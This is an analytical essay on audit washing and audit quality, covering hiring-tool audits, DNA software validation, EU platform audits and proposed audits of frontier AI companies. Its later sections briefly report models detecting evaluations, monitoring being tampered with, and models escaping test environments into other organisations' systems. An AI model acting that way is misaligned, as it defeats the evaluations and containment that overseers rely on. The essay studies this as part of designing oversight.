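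Even a weak audit can be useful to the company that pays for it. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, by Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu, warns against audit washing, or using a weak audit to lend credibility to a system that nobody has adequately checked. One vendor in the New York collection wrote that its audit had ensured no biases influenced its screening features, but the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" although demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues could not find a published audit by that auditor in which a tool had failed.

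### DNA software in court

American crime laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to interpret samples that may contain several people's DNA. An analyst enters the crime scene sample, the suspect's profile and an estimate of the number of contributors. The software produces a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence would be if the suspect were a contributor with how probable it would be if he were not. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, say that laboratories have used it in more than 690,000 cases.

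A laboratory has to run a validation study on test samples before it uses the software in real cases. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) treats these studies as audits, although the laboratories are checking their own use of the software and so lack an auditor's independence. The software's developer seems to have done part of the work in some of the studies.

The standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences issued the relevant standard, ASB 018, in 2020. The standard is meant to make laboratories find the software's limits, for example that they can trust results for samples from up to four people but not five. Jin and colleagues read five validation studies of STRmix, two from New York City and one each from Colorado, Palm Beach and Maryland. They judged that all five could count as compliant, but none set limits on the software's use based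 on the errors it had made.

The wording of the standard makes this possible. Laboratories must "address" or "consider" various matters, which they can do with little or no testing. Their test samples must represent the range of cases the laboratories intend to handle, but the laboratories do not have to state that range. Jin and colleagues therefore accepted a general statement that the software was fit for its purpose.

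Such a study can miss, for example, errors caused by a wrong estimate of the number of contributors. Analysts often get this number wrong, which can spoil the result. New York found this problem in its 2021 study because the study included the analysts' own estimates. They underestimated the number for 25 of 40 five-person samples, and the software then missed some people whose DNA was present. The laboratory wrote that a trained analyst would notice when the software's intermediate results looked odd and would run it again, but it had not tested this. Palm Beach and Maryland instead gave the software the true number, which no analyst knows in a real case.

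These findings call for caution, partly because Jin and colleagues deliberately read the standard in the most permissive way, and an accreditor might be stricter. They estimate that around 100 such studies exist, so the five in the public repository may not be typical. Two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases that involve this software. Three of the five studies were finished before the standard came out, so those laboratories cannot have been gaming it, and only Maryland's study claims to comply with it. The findings are better evidence that the standard was loose enough to approve what laboratories were already doing than that laboratories gamed it.

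This is close to means-ends decoupling, since a laboratory can meet every requirement without finding the software's limits. It could also lead to audit washing, because judges rely on the standard. In *United States v. Anderson*, the court treated the software's compliance with such standards as a reason to admit its results.

But validation studies have also kept evidence out of court. In *United States v. Ortiz* and *United States v. Johnston*, federal courts excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had validated. Because the laboratory had written down a limit, an audit-like check changed a decision that mattered to a defendant. But each written limit is a possible argument for the defence, which gives laboratories a reason not to write limits down. New York employers face much the same problem when they post a low ratio.

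### Large platforms in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 fixes some of the weaknesses of the New York law. The European Commission designates the very large platforms and search engines that face the strictest duties, so a company cannot decide for itself that it is exempt. These companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including the spread of illegal content and effects on democratic processes. Each year they must pay an independent auditor to check whether they are meeting their obligations. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to set out how it will carry out the recommendations or explain why it will not.

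Auditors have to reach their conclusions with "reasonable assurance", the same high but not absolute level of confidence that financial auditors promise. An accountant can reach that level for a company's invoices because accounting standards define a correct record, but no comparable standard defines when a video platform has done enough to protect elections. An auditor who has to give an opinion anyway will be tempted to return to the control of control, checking whether the platform wrote a risk assessment, consulted the right people and had a manager sign it off, because those are things she can check.

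The choice of auditor may make decoupling more likely. Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC already sell AI audits, as Mökander notes, and have the staff and client lists for such work. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, warn that more ambitious ways of testing algorithms may not survive the "standardising grip of traditional auditors", or the use of subcontractors and tight deadlines. They base this on the text of the laws, companies' responses to consultations and the services that audit firms advertise. Their forecast is plausible, but they made it before the platforms published their first audits in late 2024, so it is not evidence that decoupling has happened.

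The Act also lets independent researchers vetted by regulators request a platform's data to study systemic risks. The platform must either provide the data or offer an effective alternative. If a platform had a clean audit but still recommended illegal content, these researchers might be able to detect it.

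## Auditing the leading AI companies: where the warning applies and where it fails

European law obliges large platforms to hire an auditor, whereas the leading American AI companies have only promised to. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company runs controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

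The accord gave no dates, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on December 3. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

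Nobody can enforce these promises. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the accord's text leaves open whether the steps could later become law.

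The accord also does not define "auditor". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it has no rules on who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm that helped design a company's controls could therefore audit them. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but she is right about the gap. The companies hire the auditors, so presumably they also pay them, as in financial auditing.

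Existing law does little to fill the gap. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but as enacted neither requires an outside audit. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, includes a part on independent verification, but according to Duball, Congress is at an impasse.

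The federal government does test some models itself. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) describes agreements from May that let government evaluators test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, sometimes with the safeguards removed. In June an executive order added a voluntary 30-day review. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the order gives the government no power to block a launch. The framework for these reviews was still confidential in September, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release it.

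### Two more detailed designs

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels, meant to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. Higher levels give the auditor more access and rely less on the company's word:

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What the auditor does | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
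| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through its programming interface, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Runs private tests for dangerous capabilities; interviews key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals; samples of training and testing logs; records of safety decisions and past incidents | Repeats some of the company's own tests; confirms that the audited model is the one in use | Hidden training runs; problems in anything not sampled |
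| 3: high | Several years | Every model in full; training data; internal messages about safety | Monitors continuously; reviews major decisions as they happen | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware; the whole organisation | Makes unannounced inspections; tests hardware for tampering; offers bounties to whistleblowers | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

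At level 1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At level 2, she might add that she reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They consider levels 3 and 4 infeasible for now and unlikely before 2027. Their rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1, $1 million or more for level 2 and several million a year above that. Companies that spend billions on computing can easily afford this, so auditors will probably find access harder to get than money. At level 3, someone other than the audited company has to pay. Several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would get more work under such a scheme.

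The other design puts evaluators inside the companies. The heads of several AI companies called for this, and then in September 2026 more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its five conditions cover independence, diversity of views, transparency, protection and access.

An evaluator's organisation should have no other significant business with the company, and its pay should not depend on what it finds. Each company should admit several such organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff. They should be able to publish their findings after a time-limited check for sensitive material, and the company should not be able to sue them or cut off their funding over unflattering results. Evaluators should also have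 the same access to information as senior employees who do similar risk assessments, and be able to talk to staff one to one.

### Procedures, tests and judgment

Under a literal reading of the accord, the outside auditor assesses whether the company's controls work after an internal team has already checked them, which is Power's control of control. But an "evaluator" may do the job instead, and the White House's December statement refers to hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety". A company could meet that commitment by having an accounting firm review its sign-off forms or by having a laboratory attack its models, and outsiders would learn very different things from the two.

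Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare audits of models, of the technical systems around them and of governance, such as who may approve a release. A company might prefer governance audits because they cost least, stay valid longest and disrupt releases least. Tests of models need scarce specialists, can delay a launch and go out of date as people find new ways to get round the safeguards.

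Gomez and colleagues find, though, that outside assurance has so far consisted largely of security certificates and tests of particular capabilities, with little evidence that it covers company-wide governance. This matters because some failures lie in a company's decisions rather than its models. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI now faces a lawsuit over the hack. An evaluator who tested only the model would not have found the staff's warnings. Control of control, or checking a company's own checks, is a poor substitute for examining its work, but an AI company's work includes deciding when to release a model.

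The higher Assurance Levels cover both. From level 2 upward, auditors test models and interview staff to learn how they make decisions in practice, which directly checks for decoupling. The top levels mix Power's two styles of control, since they involve continuous checking by several teams, as he wanted, but very little trust.

Brundage and colleagues leave room for expert judgment by letting auditors choose their own methods and widen the scope when they find something unexpected. But they also suggest measuring the quality of audits partly by whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. That measure makes sense in a mature field, but in a young one auditors may agree because they all learned the same checklist.

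The Forum's conditions come closest to the style Power wanted more of, with evaluators who work locally, use several perspectives and argue in public. But Arthur Andersen's staff also worked inside Enron, so working closely with a company does not guarantee a good audit. The Forum's ban on evaluators having other significant business with the company addresses one of Andersen's problems. An evaluator who needs the company's cooperation every day also grows dependent on it, which is harder to address. The letter does not specify who would pay the evaluators instead of the companies.

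### Where displacement could occur

An auditor needs criteria, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no accepted and sufficiently detailed set exists for advanced AI. The obvious substitute is the company's own safety framework, in which it says which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Under the accord, the companies hire their auditors by the end of December and have their minimum standards in place a month later, so they may hire auditors before the criteria exist.

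This is the problem with BS7750, under which a factory set its own environmental targets. Auditing a company against its own framework also gives it a reason to promise less. An auditor can catch a company breaking a commitment to halt a release at a specific test score, but a commitment to "consider appropriate mitigations" is almost impossible to break. Over time, safety staff might start asking whether a release complies with the framework instead of whether it is safe. That would be colonization, though nobody has yet shown that it has happened.

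Auditors may also focus on measurable risks and neglect others. Brundage and colleagues warn that it is easy to audit "what is most legible rather than what is most risk-relevant". They compare the risks covered by company policies and by law, and find that SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave out harms that emerge from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm. They include these harms in their own plan but set aside slower changes, such as people losing skills they no longer practise.

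Even among technical risks, most measures apply to what is easiest to test, the model itself. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites earlier research finding that over 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model, while only 3% target the full system, which includes the model's tools, filters and users. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat window may still cause harm when someone connects it to other software. These figures show what people have built measures for, but they do not show that anyone stopped working on the other risks, as the family doctor said he did with epilepsy, so the crowding out remains a prediction.

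In a third kind of displacement, automated graders would replace expert auditors. These graders are AI models that score another model's answers or a company's documents. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever feasible, since no human can read millions of logs. In his 2026 essay, Power worries that auditing could become "self-referential", with algorithms checking algorithms, and that the human auditor could become a "de-skilled" curator of models that nobody fully understands.

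Power was writing about auditing in general, so applying this worry to AI safety is an inference. Models may grade well where an answer is easy to check, such as whether code runs. But deciding whether a company's safety argument holds up takes much more judgment. Experts may disagree about such an argument, and a single automated score would hide their disagreement from the reader.

### Objections to the comparison

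AI safety has no settled profession. Doctors had centuries of shared standards before they were given budgets, while people who evaluate AI models still argue about what a good evaluation is. This is a serious objection to using the word "accountingization" here, since there may be no old values for the new categories to push out. But the lack of shared standards may also make the categories more powerful. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors, and if it arrives before the field has worked out its own standards, whatever the exam covers could become the standard. A newly accredited AI auditor would have less to compare it with than British doctors had when they were given government targets, since the doctors could draw on what they had learned elsewhere and some helped to write the measures themselves.

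A more practical objection is that these companies face too little checking, not too much. Brundage and colleagues argue that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or company accounts. Power himself warned that scepticism about auditing can protect the privileges of experts, and AI companies have many such privileges. After the signing, Trump made the companies' case with much the same argument that hospital consultants used to make about medicine, telling reporters that it was hard for an outsider to get into the models because "They're very complex."

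This objection succeeds against anyone who uses Power to argue for leaving the companies alone, but it does not justify a weak audit. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap in place of federal legislation. A reassuring report from an auditor with little access could make that legislation seem less urgent, so even an under-audited company can benefit from audit washing.

Direct tests also avoid much of Power's criticism. An evaluator who spends three weeks trying to get a model to write working attack code is examining the product, like a laboratory that tests a kettle for electrical faults, so Power's argument about control of control does not apply. His argument about comfort still might, because the reader has to trust that the test measured the right thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult"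 to build evaluations that reliably measure the right thing. Someone also has to check that the company releases the model that the evaluator tested, with the same safeguards, and that again requires inspecting procedures.

The comparison with financial auditing also fails because a model can detect a test, whereas a ledger contains the same entries whether or not an auditor opens it. In its November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reported more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated. Power's theory covers employees who behave differently when the auditor visits, but not products that do. On this point the history of auditing makes the problem look easier than it is, because even an honest company and a diligent evaluator could produce a clean result that does not hold in ordinary use.

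### Signs of a substantive audit

Outsiders could look for four features that a merely ritual audit would probably lack. Current plans include few of them:

| | White House accord | AI Assurance Levels | AI Evaluator Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings can stop a release | No | No, but auditors check whether the company followed its own release rules | No, but evaluators can go straight to the board |
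| Published disagreement | No | Partly: reports include the auditor's reservations, but the public may see only a summary | Yes |
| Unannounced tests | No | Unannounced inspections at level 4 | No |
| Later checks of conclusions against incidents | No | Partly: a serious incident can trigger a new review | Partly: evaluators examine incidents |

The power to stop a release matters because the other features only produce information. Under the accord, the board committee must see that the company fixes the problems its auditors find, but the company can still release the model first. A company could close this gap by promising in the auditor's contract not to release a model until it has resolved the auditor's serious findings. Because that would give the auditor a lot of power, the company would have even more reason to choose a friendly one, so the payment problem would need solving too.

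Publishing evaluators' disagreements takes far fewer resources. If two evaluators look at the same model and only one thinks it is safe to release, a reader learns more from both opinions than from an agreed paragraph about "residual risk". Publishing both is also harder to turn into a ritual, because each evaluator has to give reasons that the other can challenge.

An unannounced inspection may catch a company cutting corners, but the model can still recognise the inspector's questions as a test, so evaluators would also need to make some tests look like ordinary use. Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments that can simulate realistic traffic and hide the tests from the company. These would help with both problems well before level 4 is feasible.

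Checking old audit conclusions against later incidents would show how reliable auditors are. The data for this is starting to become available, since the task force told companies in October to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Mascellino reports that Anthropic has already disclosed four cases in which its models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. If an auditor had approved those environments beforehand, the public should be able to find out who she was, what she had checked and why she missed the problem.
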